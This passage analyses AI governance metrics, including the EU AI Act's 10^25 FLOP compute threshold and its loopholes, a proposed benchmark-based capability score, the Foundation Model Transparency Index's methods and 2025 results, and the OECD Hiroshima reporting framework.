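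| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Safety tests and other diagnostics | No |
| Answering users' questions | No, because it is not training |

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2N FLOP, whereas learning from it takes 6N. Suppose the model with 49 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 1 trillion of them. Generation uses 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP and learning uses 2.9 × 10^23, or about 1.3 × 10^24 in total. Someone who applied 6ND only to the tokens used for learning would miss more than three-quarters of this. The Commission's general rule also covers the attempts,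 since the model could not have improved without them. As developers devote more of their compute to reinforcement learning, outsiders who know only a model's size and its training data will find it harder to estimate the total.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". The student can acquire much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the computation, and the Commission leaves the computation that trained the parent out of the student's total. If the parent generates the student's training texts, the computation used to generate them counts only if the texts stay private.

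This exception can greatly change a model's compute total without any change in the model. For example, if a parent with 500 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens for a dense student with 20 billion, the writing takes 10^25 FLOP and training the student takes another 1.2 × 10^24, so the student is above the threshold. If the developer publishes the texts, the student's total falls to 1.2 × 10^24, far below the threshold. The Commission has a practical reason for the exception, since public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Few developers would want to give rivals such a data set just to reduce their paperwork.

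When another firm modifies a model, the Commission normally treats that firm as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or training on 5.2 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of one percent of the original training compute, and a firm could undo much of a model's safety training with less than that. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

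The one-third rule can also let a modified model cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold without notification. If a firm takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The addition is only 31 percent of the original compute, so under the rule the firm does not become a provider and does not have to notify the Commission. The rule is indicative, so the Commission could still treat the firm as a provider, but it would first have to learn of the modification.

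The training total excludes the computation a model uses when it answers a question. A model with 49 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 FLOP for each token it generates, so a 500-token answer takes roughly 5 × 10^13 FLOP. Generating 100,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning takes 200 times as much, and may let the model solve problems on which the short answer failed. A developer can therefore make a released model more capable by allowing it to reason for longer, without bringing it closer to the legal threshold.

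### Compute as a proxy for risk

The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the purpose of the threshold, requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risks. Compute does predict capability when the difference in compute is large. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP will almost always be more capable than a model of the same generation trained with 10^22. Smaller differences are much less predictive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, on a smaller base model. Epoch's conclusion is an estimate because OpenAI doesn't publish its compute totals, and Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute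 again.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as the most suitable metric currently available for selecting models that deserve scrutiny, though they do not claim that it measures risk well. They point out that it correlates with capabilities and risks, that developers can quantify it early, and that outsiders can verify it. In their view, a threshold should trigger notification and closer examination, and the results should inform which precautions a developer has to take.

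The best part of this defence is that a developer can estimate compute before training, from the chips it has reserved, whereas nobody can benchmark a model until it exists. Verification is harder than Heim and Koessler's summary suggests. Anyone can check the compute figure for Llama because Meta published the parameter and token counts, but an authority would need OpenAI's internal records to check the figure for GPT-5.

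Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called them shortsighted in their present form and likely to fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that cites her essay, raises three objections: factors other than compute affect what a model can do, factors other than capability affect how risky it is, and FLOP has limits as a unit. Cohere sells language models and has an interest in where thresholds are set. But distillation supports the first objection, the second is hard to deny when the same model can run behind strict safeguards or on anyone's own computer, and the Commission's list of exceptions supports the third.

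Defenders can reply that a filter may be crude if later steps correct its mistakes. The provider of a harmless model above the EU's threshold has to compile a file of evidence and spend some months on compliance, and other laws can deal with risks that depend on how people use a model. This reply works for false alarms but is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because no later step begins unless somebody notices them. Hacker and colleagues add that reinforcement learning and more efficient training were already undermining the EU's method before the authorities had fully implemented it. On balance, Heim and Koessler are right about advance notice, because no other metric is available early enough to provide it. Hooker's objections are decisive against using FLOP to rank models or to track how dangerous they are becoming.

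More efficient training also makes any fixed threshold outdated, because developers can reach the same performance with less compute. In 2024 Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that trend has continued, performance that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, takes about 5 × 10^23 in October 2026. The projection is very uncertain, since the range of halving times gives results from 9 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^24. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the historical efficiency gains depend on scale and that small models have improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, the compute that small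 models need for a given level of performance has fallen by less.

Updating a compute threshold can mean lowering it or raising it. A regulator who wanted to cover every model above a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering it. But the AI Act's definition changes as the best models improve, so a threshold meant to identify those models has to rise as training runs grow.

### The 2026 review and the proposed alternatives

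Most of the political pressure has been for a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act.

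The European Commission had not updated the 10^25 threshold by the summer of 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. The amendments that entered into force on 27 July left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and the consolidated Article 51 of that date still contains 10^25. There is no public sign that the review has produced a result. In California, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology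 to recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, by January 2027 and every year after.

The Joint Research Centre (2025) has published six studies by outside experts on how to classify models. Neither the Centre nor the Commission has adopted their proposals. Erben and colleagues would keep the compute threshold but review and adjust it regularly, and would have developers give notice when they commit resources to the main training run. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study, which proposes the number of users as an indicator of systemic risk. This indicator would cover a popular model of modest ability, but the number of users is known only after release.

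The most developed alternative is a capability score. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine the results of several public benchmarks. They collected the scores of more than 30 models and used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted mix of scores along which the models differ most. With four benchmarks, on which 1 means that every answer is correct, the formula is

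score = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25.

Here a is the model's result on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), b on GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), c on MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and d on HumanEval (programming). The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. Hobbhahn and colleagues use, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A model with results of 0.70, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.85 scores 0.87, below the threshold. If its result on the science questions rises from 0.45 to 0.50, its score rises to 1.04, above the threshold.

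Such a score is closer to what the AI Act is meant to identify. It reflects better training data, which FLOP does not, and uses the same formula for dense, sparse and distilled models. To limit the cost, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a provider could stop early if its model scored poorly on the first test, for example below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro.

Keeping the score current would take a lot of work. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the benchmarks and the threshold updated every six months, and they thought HumanEval might already be too easy in May 2025 to separate the best models. Each change of benchmarks also makes it harder to compare old and new scores. A high general score also isn't evidence that a model poses any particular danger, such as helping people make biological weapons.

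Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but under this proposal a provider that wants to avoid the duties needs a low one. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect companies not to underperform deliberately, since customers look at the same benchmarks. They would also let the authority's own result prevail if the authority got markedly better performance by the same methods. The reputational argument is weaker than it looks, because a company could advertise a result from an elaborate setup, with many attempts per question, and submit a lower one from the plain setup that the regulator prescribes. Both results would be true, and the regulator would have to decide which described the model that customers use.

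## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Training compute and capability scores help a regulator decide which models need attention, but neither measures how much a developer tells the public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure that. Its team, with members at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their flagship foundation (general-purpose) model, giving one point for each yes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest of three editions.

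### How the team scores a company

The indicators fall into three domains, which follow a model from its raw materials to its use.

| Domain | Indicators in 2025 | Typical subjects | Average points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, compute, energy, cost | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Architecture, capabilities, risk tests, release | 13.8 |
| Downstream | 36 | Amount of use, usage policies, incident reporting | 17.8 |

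For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched public sources themselves. Since then they have asked each company for a report with an entry for every indicator. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains the change. A company knows its own documents, so it is less likely than the researchers to overlook something. Direct answers are easier to score than oblique remarks in technical papers, and the reports save the researchers a great deal of work. Companies can also use the reports to publish information for the first time.

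If a company declines to file a report, the team can write one from the company's website, technical papers and other official documents. In 2025, seven companies filed reports and the team wrote six, for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. All thirteen are published in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). For the six it wrote, the team also ran an AI agent that searched the same sources. For each company, on average, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 indicators and missed information the team had found on 8. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so the team reviewed all of its results before using them.

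Two researchers then score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions, up from about 85 percent in the earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Before the companies responded, about 31 percent of the decisions were a yes, and two people who each said yes at random that often would agree on 57 percent of decisions. The scorers achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement over chance, which is good for judgements of this kind. But both belonged to the team that wrote the criteria, so the figure is weak evidence of how closely an institute in another country would agree with them.

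Finally, the team sends each company its provisional scores. Companies have a week for a first response, and many continue the discussion by email and video call. In 2025, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average. The average score rose by 9.7 points, and the score of the Israeli developer AI21 Labs rose by 19.

### An indicator that two companies satisfied

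One upstream indicator is the question "What is the cost of building the model?" IBM earned the point by reporting an estimated $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for the search for good training settings, $2 million for the final main training run, and $2 million for later training and experiments. Writer, an American company that sells models to businesses, also earned the point by reporting $7–8 million, including about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. The other eleven companies did not earn the point. Google argued that revealing a total could compromise highly confidential business information.

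IBM's largest item is data processing, and Writer's breakdown has no entry for it, so the two totals may not cover the same things. Each company still gets one point. Anyone can read the two answers and confirm that the team was right to award the points, but outsiders can't easily check the amounts, because a model's cost is very difficult to estimate from outside the company, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

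### Results since 2023

| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the reports | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The team | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the team for the other six | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer followed with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored between 26 and 46, and Mistral scored 18. Wan and colleagues give two totals for Anthropic (43 and 46) and for Meta (28 and 31), but only the higher totals are consistent with the published average.

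Companies disclosed least about their training data. On the five indicators for the data's properties, such as size and mix of languages, they earned 15 percent of the possible points. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run used. To apply the EU's compute threshold to the other eleven flagship models, an outsider would have to estimate their training compute.

In July 2026 the index's website still showed the December 2025 results as the latest, and there appears to be no 2026 edition. References to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) are to the journal publication of the 2025 study.

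### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The average score fell by 17 points between the second and third editions, a result Stanford HAI reported under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford University (2025) presented the findings as a sign that policy intervention was urgently needed on matters such as training data and environmental impact. But the companies assessed had changed since 2024, and so had most of the indicators. Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were derived from old ones, and 9 were unchanged.

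Nine companies appear in both editions, so comparing only their scores removes the effect of the change in companies. The scores below come from Wan and colleagues and from the changes listed in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), except AI21 Labs' 2024 score, which is calculated from the 50-point rise that Bommasani and colleagues report.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
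|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic (no company report in 2025) | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral (no company report in 2025) | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of all nine | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Average of the seven that filed both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

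The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell by 6 points on average. The other 11 points of the drop in the overall average came from the change in which companies took part. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, and the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5.

Mistral alone accounts for 4 of the remaining 6 points, but its result is hard to interpret because it faced new indicators, filed no report, and had a different kind of flagship model scored. Mistral 7B, the 2024 model, had open weights (anyone could download them), while Mistral Medium 3 did not. Excluding the two companies that stopped filing reduces the average fall to 1.9 points, but this probably understates the decline, since a company that stops answering questions about its models may well have become less transparent.

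Even comparing the same companies doesn't remove the effect of the new indicators. Suppose the nine companies disclosed exactly as much in 2025 as in 2024 and still earned 55.3 percent of the points on the 45 old or adapted indicators, or 24.9 points. To score 49.2 overall, they would need 24.3 points from the 55 new indicators, or 44 percent of those available. So if the new indicators were only moderately harder than the old ones, they could account for the whole fall.

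The team made some indicators harder on purpose. In 2024, a company could earn a point with any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even one as general as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn. Several indicators now require only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them, and companies received an example answer for every indicator for the first time. IBM followed the format of these answers almost everywhere. The published totals don't show whether the харder or easier requirements had the larger effect.

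The strongest evidence of a decline comes from companies' answers to the same question in both years. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta had disclosed the type and number of its chips, but for its newer model it gave only the type and the hours they ran. These companies did disclose less, but Wan and colleagues present them only as examples. They don't give a total for the nine unchanged indicators, which could show how typical these cases are.

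The differences between companies are more informative than the average. Meta and IBM were 4 points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025, with both companies scored on the same questions that year. Harder questions alone would have lowered both scores. Some new indicators may suit a company that sells to businesses better than one that serves consumers, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

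The first two editions used the same indicators, but companies took over the reporting in the second. Part of the rise from 37 to 58 came from new disclosure, and part probably came from public information that the researchers had missed in 2023, when they searched without an AI agent.

In the founding paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani and colleagues set out to track whether developers become more or less transparent, and said they would adjust the indicators in later editions as the field changed. These aims conflict, because changing the indicators makes scores harder to compare across editions. They cite the Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of living standards, which changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s and is still among the most trusted indices of its kind. The comparison is fair, but continued trust in an index does not make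 its old and new values comparable.

Linking two versions of the index, as statistical offices do with consumer price indexes, requires scores on both for the same year, but the team scored no company on the old indicators in 2025. It would take less work to publish a second score each year for a fixed core of perhaps 40 indicators. Nine indicators are too few for this, since one changed answer would move a score out of 100 by 11 points.

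### What equal weights do to the order

Each indicator is worth one point, so a subject's share of the total score depends on how many indicators cover it. How a company acquires its training data accounts for 12 points. Releasing the model's weights, which lets outsiders test the model directly, earns one point, the same as publishing terms of use.

Lambert et al. (2023) criticized the first edition partly on this ground in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, which was also published by EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models. By their count, access to the weights and training data was worth 3 points out of 100, although researchers regard it as the core of transparency. The critics had a stake in the result because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model that the index had scored, or belonged to institutions involved in it, but their count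 is easy to confirm.

The 2025 scores of OpenAI (35) and DeepSeek (32) show how much the weights can matter. DeepSeek earned at least 7 of its points in the upstream domain, while OpenAI earned at most 3 there. A ministry concerned mainly with copyright and energy use might reasonably count that domain twice:

DeepSeek: 32 + 7 = 39 or more

OpenAI: 35 + 3 = 38 or less.

DeepSeek is now ahead. A consumer agency using the same 100 answers might care more about usage policies and incident reports, and count the downstream domain twice. OpenAI earned at least 19 points there and DeepSeek at most 12, so OpenAI would lead, with at least 54 points against at most 44.

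The top of the ranking is much more stable. IBM scores highest in all three domains, so it would stay first under any weighting of them. But most of the companies that regulators worry about are in the middle, where seven of them are within 20 points of one another.

Equal weights are practical because anyone can recalculate a total without accepting the team's opinion of what matters most. The team also publishes its decision on every indicator, so a government can apply its own weights. The domain scores are therefore a better basis than the total for comparing companies.

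### Points for missing information

Since 2025 a company can earn a point by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming the party that does. This usually applies to energy, because a developer that rents computers from a cloud provider may not know how much electricity its training run used. The team also generally awards the point if the company clearly states that a contract forbids disclosure. It introduced the rule partly in response to discussions with the companies, because some older indicators required them to report figures that only someone else could supply.

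This rule is fair to the companies, and regulators learn whom to ask. But the point no longer means that the public has the information. Writer earned all five points for data on how people use its model, although no company in the index published detailed statistics on the amount of use. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer said they lacked such data from the businesses that deploy their models, so at least some of Writer's points probably come from the rule. If one company publishes its electricity use and another names the cloud provider that knows the figure, both get the point, but a researcher can include only the first company's use in an industry total.

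A separate code for "unavailable, holder named" would distinguish the two answers. The team could still give a company credit for naming the holder, and users could see how many of the company's points came from answers that contain no data.

### Disclosure, truth and safety

The team checks whether an answer contains what the indicator requires, and accepts only the company's own communications as evidence. It does not audit the answers. An answer of $10 million would have earned IBM the same point even if its model had cost $20 million. An index could hardly audit answers without the power to inspect accounts and training records, but a government that attached legal benefits to a score would need some way to punish false answers.

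A high score is not evidence that a model is safe either. For the indicator on risk evaluation, IBM reported results between 0.81 and 0.87 on tests for harmful behaviour such as deception and violent content, where higher numbers are better. It would also have earned the point for reporting 0.20. This is appropriate for a measure of transparency, since a company that loses points for publishing bad results has a reason to hide them, but it makes the index unsuitable as a measure of systemic risk. IBM's score of 95 was for a small model, and the companies with the most compute-intensive models disclosed the least about their compute.

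The critics also argued that much of the index does not measure transparency. In EleutherAI's analogy, a gun company does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. This is a good argument against awarding a point for listing possible harms, which nine of the thirteen companies earned in 2025. It has less force against indicators that reward publishing test results, since a gun company that published its own misfire tests would be more transparent. Only four companies published a risk evaluation together with the model, and only IBM also released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat it.

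A few indicators measure what a company does rather than what it discloses. One covers whether the developer runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and another covers whether any body reviews important decisions before release. This information is useful, but including it makes the total score a mixture of openness and good corporate practice, which weakens its construct validity.

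The critics also listed more than ten questions that made no sense for an open research model, such as how the developer enforces its rules against users. A developer cannot monitor people who download its model and run it themselves. After correcting what they considered errors, the critics gave BLOOM-Z 85 percent, while no developer in the 2023 edition had scored above 54 percent. The team has since limited the index to companies, which removes much of the problem, although several of these companies still release open models.

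### Effort as a source of points

The seven companies that filed their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Companies that refuse to file may be more secretive in general, or filing may itself raise a score, because a company can report things that no outsider could find. To test these explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. The filers averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others 3.5, so the non-filers were somewhat less open even where filing could not help. The gap was wider on the other indicators, particularly in the upstream domain. On 59 percent of the upstream indicators, only companies that filed a report earned a point.

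Lambert and his co-authors had predicted that the index would become a "pay-to-win game", in which large companies hire staff to write documents for it. The results support only part of this prediction. Effort clearly raises scores, as the 9.7 points gained in the response phase also show. Money seems to matter less, because two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, finished far above Google, Amazon and Meta.

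A government could reduce how much scores depend on developers' effort by making the report compulsory. The EU has taken a step in this direction by requiring providers to publish a summary of their training data. The index team matched its 2025 indicators to the categories in the EU's template for that summary.

### Influence on companies

The best evidence of the index's influence comes from the 2024 edition. In their reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and several disclosed their training compute for the first time. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. Bommasani and colleagues admit that it is notoriously hard to establish why a company changes its behaviour, but the companies wrote the new disclosures in response to the index's questions.

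Wan and colleagues report that the 2025 index also led some companies to disclose their security measures. Eight of the thirteen companies in the index disclosed them. Public promises had achieved little on this subject. Of sixteen companies that had promised the White House to protect their models' weights from theft, eleven had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

The index's influence depends on companies' willingness to disclose information. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team approached agreed to file a report, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined and received no score. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Companies can also stop disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but withheld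 the figure for its next flagship model.

Wan and colleagues expect scores to rise from the next edition on because EU rules make the summaries compulsory. It would then be difficult to tell how much of any improvement was due to the index.

### Scorers in one country

The whole team works in the United States. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 29 points, and Wan and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the team's methods. English-language searches can miss Chinese documents, although a Chinese speaker on the team did an additional search. Some indicators are also based on Western assumptions about institutions. One is whether a developer coordinates evaluations with government bodies, which Chinese companies may do through channels that the team did not recognise.

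The Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top-scoring company. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say they did not affect the scoring. The published reports make that claim easier to check than it would be for most rankings. A foreign government might still want its own institute to do the scoring. That institute's scores might agree less closely with the team's than the team's own scorers did with each other, because their 89 percent agreement was between colleagues who could ask each other what a criterion meant.

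## Common disclosure forms without a score

Governments may be able to agree on what to ask AI companies even if they cannot agree on who should score them. Two international instruments standardise disclosure without scoring it. The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is a questionnaire that organisations answer in their own words. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies and defines the information people may need about an AI system.

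### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI later that year. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how organisations follow the code. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions, most of them open-ended.

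| Section | Questions | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Use of outside experts to assess risks |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | Protection of unreleased model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Sources of training data |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Staff training on risk policies |
| Content authentication | 2 | Watermarks on AI-generated content |
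| Safety research | 4 | Research on social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Support for digital education |

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States and eight from six other countries. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and a South Korean preparatory school all filled in the same form.

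The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026. It covers AI agents and separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role (OECD, 2026). By 19 November, the OECD's public list contained 35 reports from 2026. Ten were French, eight Japanese, seven American and four Canadian. No French organisation had reported in 2025, and France held the G7 presidency when version 2.0 came out, so encouragement from the home government probably matters a good deal.

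Some of the most important developers, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, have no report on the list. Meta and Mistral helped to develop the framework, and Mistral pledged in May to submit a report. Chinese developers cannot take part, because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation, and China meets none of these conditions. This is a serious gap for a shared international standard, though the OECD could close it by changing the eligibility rule without changing the questions.

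### What the answers look like side by side

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) compared the first 20 reports. It found that organisations identify and evaluate risks in very different ways, and that many were developing more sophisticated methods, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

Bogen and colleagues examined why the answers are hard to compare. Thirteen of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers. The reports run from 9 to 60 pages. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan to do. They also rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would help a reader judge whether a safety measure works.

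The wording of the questions caused some of this. Many ask whether an organisation does something, so a company can truthfully answer that it has a privacy policy without explaining what the policy requires. Companies also use the same words differently. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report and noticed that "safety", "quality" and "transparency" often differed slightly in meaning between reports.

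### ISO/IEC 12792 as a shared vocabulary

ISO/IEC 12792 could help with differences in vocabulary. ISO (2025) describes it as a taxonomy of information elements, meaning the pieces of information that someone could disclose about an AI system. The standard defines each element and explains how it relates to the aims of different stakeholders. It applies to any organisation and any use of AI.

Suppose two companies both report that they "red-teamed" a model before release. One had its own staff try to break the model for an afternoon, while the other paid outside specialists to do so for a month. If both reported the method, the testers and the duration in a common format, a reader could see the difference at once.

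A taxonomy leaves the most contested decisions to its users. A government or a buyer has to choose which elements a company must disclose, in how much detail, to whom and how often, and someone has to check the answers. This makes the standard easy to adopt, because countries with different laws can use the same definitions. It also means that two companies could both follow the standard and disclose different things. The standard has no equivalent of the OECD's public collection of reports. Its text costs 181 Swiss francs, which is a small obstacle for a company but an annoying one for members of the public who want to look up a definition.

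### Turning an answer into a number

The treatment of risk evaluation before release shows how far these instruments are from a metric. The Hiroshima form asks each organisation to describe how it tests whether a model or system is fit to move beyond development. A later question asks which of those test results the organisation publishes.

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer on testing is one sentence that refers readers to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website. Anthropic answered seven of the eight questions on risk identification and evaluation with references of this kind, and answered "yes" to the eighth, a yes-or-no question. In response to the question about publishing information, it wrote that all the types of information listed are publicly available and linked to the system card (a document on a model's abilities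 and tests) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Bogen and colleagues report that TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, marked multiple sections of its report as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. By their count, the report is still 43 pages long, compared with 10 for Anthropic's, so length does not indicate how much a company discloses about testing.

Anyone scoring these reports would first have to decide whether linked documents count. Anthropic's answer on testing would get no marks if only the text on the form counts, but could get full marks if the linked pages count too. Anthropic updates the Hub with each new model, so a scorer who followed the link a year later would read about different tests. The scorer would therefore need to save a copy of every linked page on the day of submission.

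The treatment of "not applicable" can matter just as much. Suppose that a scorer divides risk evaluation into ten items, and a deployer satisfies two, fails two and marks six as not applicable. Its score is

2 ÷ 10 = 20 percent if the six items count as failures

2 ÷ (10 − 6) = 50 percent if the scorer leaves them out.

If all ten items apply to a developer and it satisfies four, it scores 40 percent. That puts it above the deployer under one rule and below it under the other. Leaving out items that don't apply is fairer to companies with a narrow role, but it also gives every company a reason to say that awkward questions don't apply to it. Version 2.0 reduces this problem by matching questions to roles, though a scorer would still have to check that each company had chosen its role honestly.

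The scorer would also need to define a sufficient answer. Bogen and colleagues suggest follow-up questions that could serve as items, such as whether a report explains how the company ranks risks, who can decide in a high-risk situation, and how independent the safety team is of the product teams. These questions are much more specific than the original one, and choosing them means deciding what good disclosure consists of. Governments don't have to agree on that to use a common form without a score.

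### The case for stopping at the form

The companies made the main argument for doing without a score. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) report in *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* that many companies argued nobody should use the reports for ranking without considering differences in business models. The researchers concluded that simple rankings could weaken the incentive to take part.

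Companies that might rank badly have an interest in saying this, and nobody has tested whether they would leave. The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a rough comparison. Microsoft declined to take part in its 2025 edition, and Anthropic filed no report for it, but both submitted Hiroshima reports in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's first was the longest of the 24. However, IBM, Writer and Meta filed reports for the index and have none on the OECD's list. The lack of a ranking may attract some companies, but other factors also affect whether they report.

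The argument about gaming is stronger. Without a score, a company gains nothing by publishing an easy document to pass a cut-off, and nobody has to defend how each question is weighted. Companies can still use the form for advertising. Bogen and colleagues found that some small developers mixed substance with promotion, and that some of the largest developers relied on documents they had written for their own purposes and were vague about how their policies work in practice.

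Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed also valued preparing a report, because departments had to agree on who was responsible for what. That benefit doesn't depend on whether outsiders can compare the reports.

### The case for going further

Bogen and colleagues argue that a company with unusually good safety practices gets little credit for them if readers cannot tell its report from an average one, and that companies may resist better comparisons for fear of exposing their own gaps. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to develop the framework had submitted a report by the time of their study. They also surveyed 110 people who work on AI. About half knew of the framework but not in any detail, and reports with so few informed readers can't put much pressure on companies.

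Verification is the larger weakness. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information, but somebody else would first have to discover the inaccuracy. Ema and colleagues would give this job to government agencies and courts, which can act against deceptive practices, and have journalists, researchers and civil society look for false claims.

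An essay on the OECD's website, *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, compares the Hiroshima reports to the standardised risk disclosures of large financial institutions. The comparison is too generous, because national authorities validate the figures that banks report, whereas most Hiroshima answers are unverified prose.

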